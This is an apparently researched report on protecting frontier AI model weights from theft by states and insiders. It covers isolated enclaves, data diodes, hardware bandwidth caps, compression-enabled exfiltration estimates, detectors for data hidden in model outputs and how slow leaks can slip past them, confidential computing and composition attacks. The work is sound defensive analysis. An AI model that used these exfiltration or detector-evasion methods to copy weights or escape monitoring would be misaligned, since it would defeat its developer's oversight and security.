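| Availability | The site may answer late or stop for a while | The chance to exploit hurried repairs | Guaranteed immediate answers |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Remote access and malicious updates | Online tools and quick fixes |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Flaws in features that the site doesn't need | Cheap, widely tested products |
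| Materials | Few physical inputs | Chances to bring in altered parts | Easy repairs and upgrades |
| People | As few as possible on site | Chances to recruit or plant an insider | Hands-on troubleshooting |

The first decision makes several of the others easier. If the site can stay down for days, the owner doesn't need technicians on hand around the clock or spare parts stored inside. An owner who insists on constant service loses much of this benefit.

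Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose datacenter has "limited upside". They also say their approach let executives agree on a strategy in two days, compared with two months. That speed supports using the method to make decisions, but it isn't evidence that the resulting site would withstand an attack. They add that the design can become both general and accurate only with help from subject experts, so the method doesn't replace people who know how spies work.

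### A site that still has to do research

A company can't prune this heavily where it develops its models. Thiergart and colleagues want researchers to be able to train, study and change models at SL5, so they limit the problem in other ways.

The first step is to limit the number of models. SL5 covers only models that pass capability thresholds set by the company, and lower-risk models can run under less strict rules. This saves a lot of work, but it makes security depend on the company's forecast of what a model can do. If the forecast is too low, the model may be poorly protected until the company notices the mistake, and someone may have copied the weights by then.

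The strictest rules also apply only in a small part of the SL5 Network, in isolated zones called Weight Enclaves. These hold the systems that need direct access to the weights of covered models. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs in an enclave, so nobody may write and run code there interactively. Outside the enclaves, AI models may write and run experiments without a full human review if they use confined machines with few privileges, which lets the company try out ideas quickly.

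Because the draft is an overlay, companies that already follow NIST's catalog only have to deal with what is new. Version 0.1 covers 43 controls from ten of NIST's control families. NIST (2026) put the overlay on the agenda of its workshop on AI datacenter security, in the same session as RAND's SL3 standard. The talk brought the draft before the agency that publishes the underlying catalog, though a talk isn't an endorsement.

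The full overlay is meant to build on Impact Level 6, a set of US Defense Department requirements for cloud systems that handle secret information. Version 0.1 starts with the slowest measures rather than the most protective ones, so a company that did everything in it and nothing else would have a well-shielded building and carefully chosen chips but might lack basic protections that the draft assumes are already in place.

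Starting early has another drawback, because some of the slow decisions depend on open questions. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether shielded racks must meet the full NSA specification or only a weaker one. A company that starts building now has to guess or follow the stricter option. The stricter option is probably better for walls and floor plans, which are hard to change later, but it makes sense to wait on anything the company can add in a few months.

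Comer and Young's criticism of general-purpose sites applies to this approach, since a research network has to run many kinds of software for many people. Defenders of the approach would probably reply that a site with fixed software can't do research. Both points seem right, and a company might need both kinds of site.

### A site that only answers questions

In RAND's 2026 design, the secure inference data center (SIDC) has fixed software and runs only finished models. RAND describes the method as going from "concept to circuit", meaning the same security strategy shapes everything from the site's purpose down to its electronics, and every part has only the features it needs.

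The design divides the site into partitions called realms. Data diodes carry data between parts of the system in one direction only. In a common type, an optical fiber runs from a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other. The receiving side has no light source on that fiber, so it can't send anything back along it, whatever software an attacker installs.

Computers normally confirm what they have received, but a diode blocks confirmations from reaching the sender. To compensate, the sender can send each message several times or add extra data that helps the receiver repair errors.

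A site that answers questions needs data to flow both in and out. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application unrelated to RAND's design, describes a general solution with one diode leading into the more secure side and another leading out. The following route for a question is a simplified illustration of how diodes, partitions and strict message formats can work together, not RAND's wiring plan:

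1. A user outside the site types a question. A gateway converts it to a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length with no attachments.
2. The question crosses the inbound diode and reaches a receiving partition.
3. A checker compares the question with the permitted format and discards it if it doesn't fit.
4. The question moves to the partition that holds the weights, where the accelerators compute an answer using fixed software.
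5. Another checker tests the format and length of the answer.
6. The answer crosses the outbound diode and returns to the user.

An attacker who took over the receiving partition could read the questions but would need another flaw to reach the weights. Even after taking over the partition that holds the weights, the attacker would have to send them out through a channel meant for short texts.

RAND calls for formal verification of the rules for passing messages between partitions, since every message is a chance to attack the next partition. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* demonstrates a related approach. A tool automatically turns a formal grammar for the permitted message format into a configuration for a programmable chip, which then checks each message against the grammar. Such a checker can be much simpler than ordinary software on a general-purpose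 computer, so an attacker has less to exploit.

None of these parts can check what a message means. A diode controls only the direction of data, so an outbound diode would carry weights as easily as answers. A format checker would accept a grammatical answer even if a compromised machine had hidden a few bits of the weights in its choice of words. An inbound diode does little against sabotage, because harmful data can travel in the permitted direction. The designers therefore also have to limit how much data leaves the site and keep any one question from changing how the site handles the next.

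RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make SIDCs unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software also creates a security problem, because if someone discovers a flaw after the site opens, engineers may have to either leave it in place or open a carefully guarded route for changes.

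The biggest limit of an SIDC is that it can't protect copies of the model kept elsewhere. A company has to train the model at another site and bring the weights to the SIDC. If the training site keeps a copy at SL3, a state can attack that site instead. An SIDC can therefore keep the weights secret at SL5 only if every other copy is equally secure or has been destroyed. The SIDC can still protect users' questions and prevent tampering with the model on site, which may be reason enough for a government to want one.

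### From "not yet" to "today"

RAND's statement that companies can build SIDCs today sounds like a reversal. In a 2024 report, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and warned that adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites that report for the view that protection against the most capable states could take many years.

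The SIDC's narrower scope probably explains much of the difference, because RAND could give up whatever was too hard to protect. Data diodes and formal methods both existed in 2024, so explaining the change doesn't require a technical breakthrough.

The two statements also concern different stages of work. "Can be built" means that the necessary technologies exist. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is based on analysis rather than experience with a working site. Prototypes may show that two proven technologies are hard to combine, or that users won't accept the restrictions. RAND could therefore be right, and SL5 could still be years away for a company that wants to train and improve its best models.

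### When attackers ignore the limits

The obvious weakness of bounding the problem is that attackers can violate the designers' assumptions. For example, an attacker can look for radio signals if the designers assume that data leave only through cables, or plan a six-year operation if they assume three. Because RAND and the task force publish their assumptions, attackers may also learn them and target whichever looks weakest.

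Assumptions can also become false without an attacker's help. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the Mars lander's requirements may have left out the false sensor signals because the software wasn't supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. Engineers then decided to start it early to spread out the processor's work. A datacenter could have the same problem if its designers assume that answers are short and another team later lets the model send large files.

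Defenders respond by writing their assumptions down and revising them when they stop being true. For example, Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit on outgoing data works only if a model is much larger than the output people need from it, and that a company needs other controls if this condition doesn't hold. They also list open questions, such as whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and say that new evidence may change the requirements. Leveson and Thomas likewise tell analysts to record which losses they have left out and to revise the list of hazards as the work goes on.

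Writing assumptions down as conditions works well when designers know they are making them. A written condition can have an owner, a test and a rule for what happens if it fails. For example, a company could check the condition on model size before every release and refuse to deploy a model that breaks it. Without the written condition, a team that changes the model's size may not know that security depends on it.

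The reply is weaker for assumptions nobody has noticed and for parts that are slow to change. A company can rewrite an access rule in a day but may need years to replace a chip or a building. The SIDC's fixed software makes this worse because it slows down the site's owner as well as keeping attackers from changing the site. Outside experts can find some of the unnoticed assumptions by trying to break the design before construction starts, when changes are still cheap.

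A defender who refuses to set limits and works from a list of known attacks still assumes that the list includes the attack that will happen. The layers of defense that RAND asks for can help if they depend on different assumptions. A cap on outgoing data depends on the model being large, encryption depends on the keys staying secret, and a rule that two people must approve an action depends on at least one of them being honest.

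## How can isolation and a bandwidth limit keep weights inside?

Thiergart and colleagues put covered models behind two boundaries. An air gap surrounds the SL5 Network, and inside that network a second boundary surrounds each Weight Enclave. Researchers send code and questions across the inner boundary and need results back, but hardware limits how much data can leave per second. Weights are much larger than most useful results, so a slow enough link can carry the results while making it impractical to steal the weights.

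### What runs where

The SL5 Network can include several datacenters and remote offices, for example in San Francisco, as long as every site meets the SL5 rules and encrypts its links to the others, so a researcher can work far from the machines that hold the model. Each Weight Enclave, however, must fit inside one physical facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

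| Zone | What runs there | Which code may run | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world | Public services, ordinary company computers | Whatever the company allows | No SL5 restriction |
| SL5 Network, outside the enclaves | Researchers' daily work, lower-risk models, experiments that AI models write and run | Code without full human review on confined machines; mostly approved software elsewhere | Nothing by network |
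| Weight Enclave | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) on covered models | Only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding | Results over a slow link; anything bigger on encrypted physical media |

### A training job and a research question

Suppose a researcher wants to train a covered model on a new set of math problems. The details are invented but follow the draft's rules.

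1. The researcher writes the training code in the SL5 Network and tries it out on a smaller, lower-risk model.
2. The math problems come from outside, so they wait in a separate staging area until the company has screened them.
3. The company tests the code and signs it cryptographically.
4. Code and data enter a Weight Enclave, where the accelerators check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned.
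5. The job runs for a week. The updated weights stay in the enclave, and only short progress reports leave over the slow link.
6. On the third day, the job crashes. The researcher can't log in and look around, so they read the error report, fix the code outside the enclave, and have it tested and signed again.

Researchers would probably notice the rules most at the last step. A fix that takes ten minutes on an ordinary research cluster could take a day if the tests are slow.

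A simpler case is the researcher asking the model to design an experiment. Suppose the model thinks for 20,000 tokens before writing a 500-token plan. If software in the enclave strips out the thinking, about 2 kilobytes leave instead of 82. Less capable models in the wider SL5 Network can then carry out the plan. Thiergart and colleagues suggest both measures for saving bandwidth, along with combining results before sending them and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Stripping out the thinking means that any monitor that reads it has to run inside the enclave too.

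### What signatures don't prove

A signed program can still be dangerous, because the signature shows only that the company approved it and that nobody has changed it since. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight. It looks harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly to extract the whole model. Letting an engineer choose how a program measures the model's error is also risky, because a well-chosen measure would reveal the weights.

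A compromised host computer might also leak data by running small authorized operations in an unintended order, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. The accelerator could enforce an approved order, or engineers could merge the operations into larger blocks and check that these don't leak data. The draft leaves open whether either approach is feasible for training and the other work that enclaves have to do.

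Existing research software makes the weights harder to isolate. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools give full access to the weights, so they wouldn't satisfy even its SL3 rules. A company would have to rewrite or replace these tools. Even then, it should expect that hostile code may someday run in an enclave.

### A limit that works without an alarm

Unlike most defenses against data theft, a bandwidth limit works even if nobody notices the theft. If the hardware can send only 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls every computer in the enclave can't send more. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker with administrator rights could change a software setting. RAND suggests using cables with limited capacity. A data diode, as in RAND's SIDC design, restricts which direction data can travel rather than how much can be sent.

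The minimum time needed to steal the weights over a link is their size divided by the link's speed. Two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, could leave in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower link is still useful because it carries roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set a speed. In 2024, RAND suggested three limits:

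- At SL3, researchers may run arbitrary code on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year.
- At SL4, hardware holds all continuous connections together to a share such as 5 percent per year.
- At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network per month in any form, including discs and paper.

The table applies these limits to a two-terabyte model. It assumes that the attacker uses the whole allowance.

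| Limit | Full weights | Compressed tenfold | Compressed hundredfold | Text per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 31 million tokens |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days | 2 days | 31,000 tokens |
| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | 4 months | 12 days | 4,800 tokens |
| 5 percent per year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks | 790 tokens |
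| 1 percent per year (RAND, SL3) | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year | 160 tokens |

Oddly, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size, so a fixed number of gigabytes is a poor rule when model sizes vary so much. The SL4 limit would still apply to network connections, since each level includes the ones below it.

Small allowances also add up. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 gigabyte of output per month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. In a year, an attacker could take 1.2 percent of a one-terabyte model through one account, or 60 percent through all 50.

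### How small can a thief make the weights?

A thief doesn't need an exact copy. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work well and run fast. A thief can take a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how far they could compress a model's weights. They split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a shared list, storing only the list and the position of each match. They then compressed the remaining error the same way. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this reduced storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. To repair the damage from compression, they trained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what its developer had used. The repaired model scored 54.9 percent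 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

Brown and colleagues conclude that attackers could compress models 16-fold to 100-fold with little downside. The evidence for the upper end is weaker. Compressing a model with 7 billion weights to 2.26 bits per weight lowered its score on the same test from 70.5 to 61.2 percent, although the model got only a twentieth as much repair training. For a model with 70 billion weights, they found that 160-fold compression hardly distorted the weights, but they didn't test how well the resulting model worked.

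Tenfold compression therefore seems like a sensible minimum to plan for, and it cuts the 185 days to 18.5. RAND similarly advised in 2024 assuming four bits per weight and an effective size at least ten times smaller than the actual size. It added that in models that use only some of their parts for each token, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take from a public AI service, where the attacker hides the weights in answers to fake accounts:

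days = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (bits per account per day × accounts × share of bits that can hide data)

The example model has 1.8 trillion weights, a size chosen to roughly match GPT-4. The attacker receives only text answers, has 200,000 fake accounts and can use a tenth of the bits in those answers, where both numbers are upper estimates. The theft then takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. If each account also gets one image per day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. The estimate doesn't account for a busier attacker being easier to notice, or for the chance that compressing the weights on the victim's own machines might reveal the attack.

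None of the three defenses the researchers tried replaces a limit on outgoing data. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent more costly to compress. Another defense regularly transforms the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This is easy to undo for a single layer but seems much harder for a whole model. The most successful defense was a hidden watermark, which survived further training. It helps the owner trace a stolen model but doesn't stop the theft, and the researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

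### Compressing the useful output

An OC5 operation can last for years, so its planners may be happy to wait 185 days. A company can work backward from how long it needs the weights to stay secret:

speed limit = model size ÷ (assumed compression × required time)

If two terabytes of weights can be compressed tenfold, a limit of about 17 kilobits per second would make sending them out take three years. That rate carries about 530 tokens of plain text per second, which isn't much for a company full of researchers and AI agents, but the company can also compress its own output.

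In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then used a language model to encode them. The encoding saves space because a language model can predict much of the text, and predictable words need few bits. Together, these steps shrank answers to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size. The 17-kilobit link could then carry the content of roughly 15,000 tokens per second, minus any detail lost in the rewriting. However, the encoding software would have to run inside the enclave, so it would also need to be reviewed.

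In a more extreme version, a small model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits cross the boundary. The small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only the stronger model had solved before on easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Most of this gain probably came from the extra thinking, because the small model did nearly as well on most of the benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On school math problems it had previously failed, it solved 19 percent alone and 23 percent with the stronger model's help. On competition math, it did better alone. Short rewritten answers look like the more practical way to save bandwidth.

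### Checking answers for hidden data

A bandwidth limit caps how fast data can move, regardless of what the data contain. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* distinguishes such limits from network taps, which collect the content so that other computers can rerun the work and compare the results. For a language model, this comparison can reveal hidden data.

A model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, using a number called a seed. A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same token. An attacker who hides data in the choice of words has to pick different tokens at least some of the time. Tiny rounding differences between machines also cause mismatches, mostly when two tokens are almost tied, so a careful attacker can make the changed tokens look like rounding errors.

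*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tested this kind of check on a model with 30 billion weights. The check limited the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with false alarms below 1 percent. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any single answer to be detected. The detector in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore adds up the evidence across answers, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 percent. In tests on four open models with up to 32 billion weights, it raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, when the attacker didn't know the seed.

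An attacker who knew the seed could change only tokens that were almost tied, and was much harder to catch. On one model, the detector found a leak of 0.0258 bits per token. On another, it missed a leak of 0.0304 bits per token for all 250 answers in the test. Over the 1-megabit link, the missed leak would be about 950 bits per second. At that rate, stealing two terabytes would take more than 500 years, or about five years with hundredfold compression, but stealing an encryption key would take less than a second.

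The checking computer needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be at least as secure as the one it checks. The promised false-alarm rate holds only while the model, the software and the typical questions stay the same. An AI company changes these often and would have to recalibrate the detector each time. The method covers only text the model generates, so an attacker could still hide data in training logs or measurements of the model's inner workings.

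### Ways around the limit

The calculation of 185 days assumes that the weights can leave only through the slow link, but they could also leak through side channels. MIRI suggests that affordable defenses could limit this leakage to around kilobits per second for a server rack or a group of racks. At 1 kilobit per second, two terabytes would take about 500 years to leak. But a thousand racks leaking at that rate would together match the 1-megabit link.

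Extra copies of the model have a similar effect. If a company keeps the same model in ten enclaves with a 1-megabit link each, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each one and finish in 18.5 days without any compression. The company therefore needs to limit the total bandwidth of all its enclaves.

Data that leaves an enclave is still inside the air-gapped SL5 Network, so a thief also has to get it across the outer boundary. That may be the easier step for an insider, because two terabytes fit on a thumb-sized drive. The company should therefore check the wider network for accumulating weight data, because a slow leak would have to collect there before someone could carry it out.

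### Do output limits work in practice?

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some called them an "incredibly useful prevention tool" that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

Both sides may be right about different sites. A public AI service often sends out hundreds of gigabytes per day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A limit that allowed 500 gigabytes of normal traffic per day would also let two terabytes out in four days. An enclave that serves a few hundred researchers can manage with a far lower limit.

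Automated research could change this. Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI agents in its enclaves and each sends out 100 tokens per second. They would need a link of 320 megabits per second, which could carry two terabytes of weights in about 14 hours. The model would no longer be much larger than its useful output, so the company would need other controls. Moving more of the agents' work into the enclaves would reduce this traffic, but it would also put more code next to the weights. The optimists' case is strongest for a company that sends out short results, and it gets weaker as AI agents do more of the research.

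Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls the company has placed on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights, and calls them more experimental than its other measures. To set them up, the company had to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It also said it may eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

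This is some evidence that a working AI company can operate under output limits, but Anthropic didn't publish the speeds it allowed or say how much the limits slowed its staff down. The controls were also part of a program whose scope excluded attacks by states that specifically target the company. They were meant to give defenders time to notice a theft, whereas an SL5 limit has to work even if defenders never notice.

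### Why training across several sites may be impossible

The bandwidth limit also slows the company's own transfers. When one datacenter is too small for a training run, a company can spread the run over several. Each site has a copy of the model and uses different data to calculate a gradient, which is used to adjust the weights. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and make the same adjustments to every copy.

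A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. For a trillion weights at 16 bits each, each exchange is two terabytes, which would take 185 days over a 1-megabit-per-second link. Ordinary training exchanges gradients after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the company would have to cut the traffic more than a millionfold, by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often.

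A fast link between the enclaves would solve the problem, but a thief could also use it to take the weights out quickly. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in a row. Version 0.1 requires any data above the bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which they acknowledge may make training across several sites infeasible.

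They offer one "speculative" way around it: reinforcement learning with a single exchange of gradients per day, carried between sites on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever worked. The attempts take up much of the computing time, and each site can make them independently, so a daily exchange is less of a handicap than in ordinary training. But the sites would work all day from weights last updated the day before, and the draft cites no test of whether a frontier model would learn well this way.

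Storage media can easily carry two terabytes per day, which is equivalent to a constant 185 megabits per second. However, this would add up to 60 terabytes per month, 1,200 times the limit in RAND's 2024 benchmark for data leaving an isolated network. A thief with an old copy of the model might also be able to update it with stolen gradients, if they could decrypt them. The company would have to guard the courier's route almost as carefully as the enclaves, or build one site large enough for the whole training run.

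## How are weights protected while chips are using them?

Encryption protects weights in storage and on their way to an accelerator, but the accelerator normally has to decrypt them before using them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) mentions techniques for computing on encrypted data, but says they aren't yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. Designers therefore try to confine the decrypted weights to the accelerator.

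The main obstacle is the host computer, which normally loads the weights, issues the commands and can read the accelerator's memory. It also runs an operating system and many other programs, so an attacker with a stock of zero-days has a good chance of taking it over. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the host during processing, inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

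RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for weights at SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's conditions, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, create and store the key to the weights itself, and run only code that the company has specified, audited and signed in advance.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, describe a prototype that doesn't trust the host at all. The draft SL5 standard cites it as a promising approach. Suppose that one company owns both the model and the question. Slightly simplified, the process works like this:

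1. The accelerator starts up, checks that its firmware (its built-in software) carries the manufacturer's signature, and proves to the company that it is a genuine chip running that firmware.
2. The company and the accelerator agree on a secret key. Their messages pass through the host, but the host can't work out the key from them.
3. The company uses this key to encrypt the weights, the question and the small programs that will do the computing. It adds a cryptographic checksum to each, which reveals any later change.
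4. The host copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted question into the accelerator's memory.
5. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory.
6. The accelerator checks that it has the right programs in the right order, and only then decrypts the weights and the question.
7. It computes the answer and encrypts it.
8. It gives the host access to the part of memory that holds the encrypted answer.
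9. It erases the question before accepting the next one. The weights stay decrypted but out of the host's reach until the session ends, when the accelerator erases them too.

The accelerator cuts off the host before decrypting the weights, because otherwise the host would have a moment in which to copy them. A hostile host might try to interrupt the cutoff, but the accelerator won't decrypt anything until its own memory manager confirms that the host is locked out.

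### What the accelerator needs

The table lists the features that Thiergart and colleagues require of accelerators in a Weight Enclave.

| Feature | What it does | Attack it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Holds an identity key from the factory and other secret keys where the host can't read them | Passing off a fake or simulated accelerator as a real one |
| Attestation | Signs a record of the chip's identity and the firmware it started with | Getting someone to send weights to a machine with altered firmware |
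| Memory isolation | Lets the accelerator refuse the host access to its memory | Reading decrypted weights from a compromised host |
| Encrypted links | Encrypt everything that accelerators send each other | Tapping the connections between chips |
| Signed firmware | Rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature | Replacing the firmware to switch off the other protections |
| Signed code | Rejects programs that the company hasn't approved | Running a program that copies out the weights |
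| Tamper protection | Detects physical interference and may erase secrets in response | Opening or probing the chip to read data during computation |

Ordinary engineering tools can undo much of this protection. Accelerators usually let engineers inspect memory, take snapshots of it and measure how long operations take, and a thief could use the same tools. Dhar and colleagues block the commands for doing this. NVIDIA disables its GPUs' performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. It also offers a development mode in which the counters work, so a company should refuse to send weights to a chip in that mode.

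The draft requires both link encryption, which stops someone who taps the connection between two accelerators, and an encrypted path through the host, which stops someone who controls the host. Tamper protection has to cover the key store and also the computing cores and memory, where the weights are readable. The draft lets each company choose the mechanism. None of these features would help much against someone who altered the chip's design at the factory.

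### What attestation doesn't prove

An attestation shows which software started on which chip, but that software may still have flaws. If a company fixes a dangerous bug in an approved program but forgets to withdraw its approval of the old version, an attacker can install the old version, pass the attestation check and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

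Many systems keep the key to the weights in a separate key management service, which releases it to any machine with a valid attestation. An attacker who takes over the right administrator's account can change the rules so that the service releases the key to any machine. Creating the key inside the TEE, as RAND wants at SL5, avoids that. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage for a key, so the company may have to keep a TEE running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory, where a power failure could destroy it.

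Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that a company can keep encrypted weights in less secure storage, such as an ordinary cloud service. This looks unwise at SL5, because a thief who has the encrypted file needs only the tiny key. The thief could also keep the file for years and wait for someone to break the encryption or steal the key.

The paper covers only inference, but a model's weights exist before anyone encrypts them for use. If the company trains the model outside a TEE, it has readable copies of the weights, so it would have to secure the training machines and destroy those copies afterward. Alternatively, it could train inside a TEE as well. The draft standard covers more than the paper does, because its accelerator rules apply to everything in a Weight Enclave, including training.

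### How permitted operations can add up to a leak

Memory isolation and signed code don't rule out composition attacks, in which a compromised host runs approved operations in a harmful order. Suppose one approved operation loads weights into a working area and another copies finished results to where the host can collect them. The accelerator needs both operations, but if the host can run the second right after the first, it may receive a piece of the weights instead of a result. Every signature would still be valid because both operations are genuine. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that current commercial accelerators had no mechanism against such attacks.

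One way to protect the weights is to have the model's owner approve the whole sequence of programs. In the Ascend-CC prototype, the owner computes a checksum over the ordered list of programs. After locking out the host, the accelerator computes its own checksum from the tasks it has received and decrypts the weights only if the two match. The accelerator also tracks what each area of memory is for and lets the host copy out only the area that holds the model's output.

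The other answer uses fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on an accelerator, and fusing means merging several into one that the host can't interrupt or rearrange. Engineers then verify that no kernel leaks data, alone or combined with the others. Fusing makes this much easier because it leaves fewer sequences to check. A host could build 3.2 million five-step sequences from 20 separate kernels, but only 243 from three fused ones. Thiergart and colleagues note that companies could do this without help from the chip maker, though it may make their software more complicated. They would probably also have to repeat some checks whenever researchers changed the model's design.

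Both answers suit a finished model best, because it runs much the same operations for every token. Research is less predictable. In one common way of using PyTorch, a popular AI programming tool, each operation runs as soon as it reaches the accelerator, so there is no complete list to approve beforehand. Weight Enclaves already forbid interactive coding, the hardest case, but two interpretability experiments may still need quite different operations. And if the company approves a program that reveals too much, the accelerator will still run it in the approved order, and the bandwidth limit will have to contain the damage.

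### How much speed does the Ascend-CC prototype lose?

Dhar and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich built Ascend-CC on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. They changed its firmware and other software but not the hardware. On Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the protections generally slowed inference by less than 0.1 percent.

The slowdown was larger for a tiny model with 125 million weights. It was 16 percent with an input of 50 tokens, but only 0.9 percent with about 2,000 tokens. This is probably because the encryption takes a similar amount of time in each case, so it adds proportionally more to a short computation. Preparing the tiny model also took 50 to 71 percent longer, but this happens only once per session.

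These results are good evidence that a company can shut out the host without losing much speed. They are weaker evidence that the design would stop a state, because the security analysis is an informal argument that excludes side channels. The tests used a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory and processed one request at a time. A frontier model needs many accelerators, so a full-scale version would also have to encrypt the links between them and check all of their tasks.

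### How close are NVIDIA's chips?

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have several of the features requested in the draft, but they don't protect the weights on their own. Their confidential mode also requires a central processor (CPU) with security features from Intel or AMD, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). These features create a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer on the host that the rest of the host can't read. The protected virtual machine can receive the keys to the model after an attestation service checks both the GPU and the CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

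The weights may be readable on the CPU before they reach the GPU, so a company has to trust the CPU, its firmware and the operating system inside the virtual machine. An attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to be able to refuse access even if the host is compromised.

Blackwell improves on the previous generation, Hopper, by encrypting the links between GPUs in groups of up to eight. Hopper left these links unencrypted in its multi-GPU confidential mode. Speed isn't much of an obstacle. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, and in its own test on a model with 397 billion weights, each GPU's output fell by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the length of the inputs and the number of simultaneous requests.

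The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026 and now says is in full production, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GPUs have up to 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 20 terabytes in total, so a two-terabyte model would easily fit inside one protected rack. For traffic between racks, NVIDIA supplies network cards that can encrypt data at high speed.

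Vera Rubin replaces the Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA's own Vera CPU. TechSpot notes that Vera supports confidential computing across CPU and GPU, which NVIDIA's earlier Grace CPU did not. A company would have fewer suppliers to trust, but the CPU is still part of the protected system. Vera Rubin therefore seems to close the gap in link encryption more clearly than the gap in independence from the host.

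Bigger protected systems are also harder to check. At the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, an NVIDIA talk covered the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. Even a smaller system is hard for outsiders to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, which calls it proprietary and highly complex. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA. An SL5 company that wants its own team to search for zero-days would probably need much better access to the design than the public has.

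### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA, however, aims to protect against "basic physical attacks" and excludes only "sophisticated" ones, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Research published in the following months showed that attackers need little equipment to defeat the CPUs on which Blackwell's protection depends.

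Three attacks on trusted execution environments became public in the fall of 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later, *TEE.fail* extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the type in newer servers. Its developers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, needed physical access to the server and equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. RAND assumes a budget of $1 billion for an OC5 operation.

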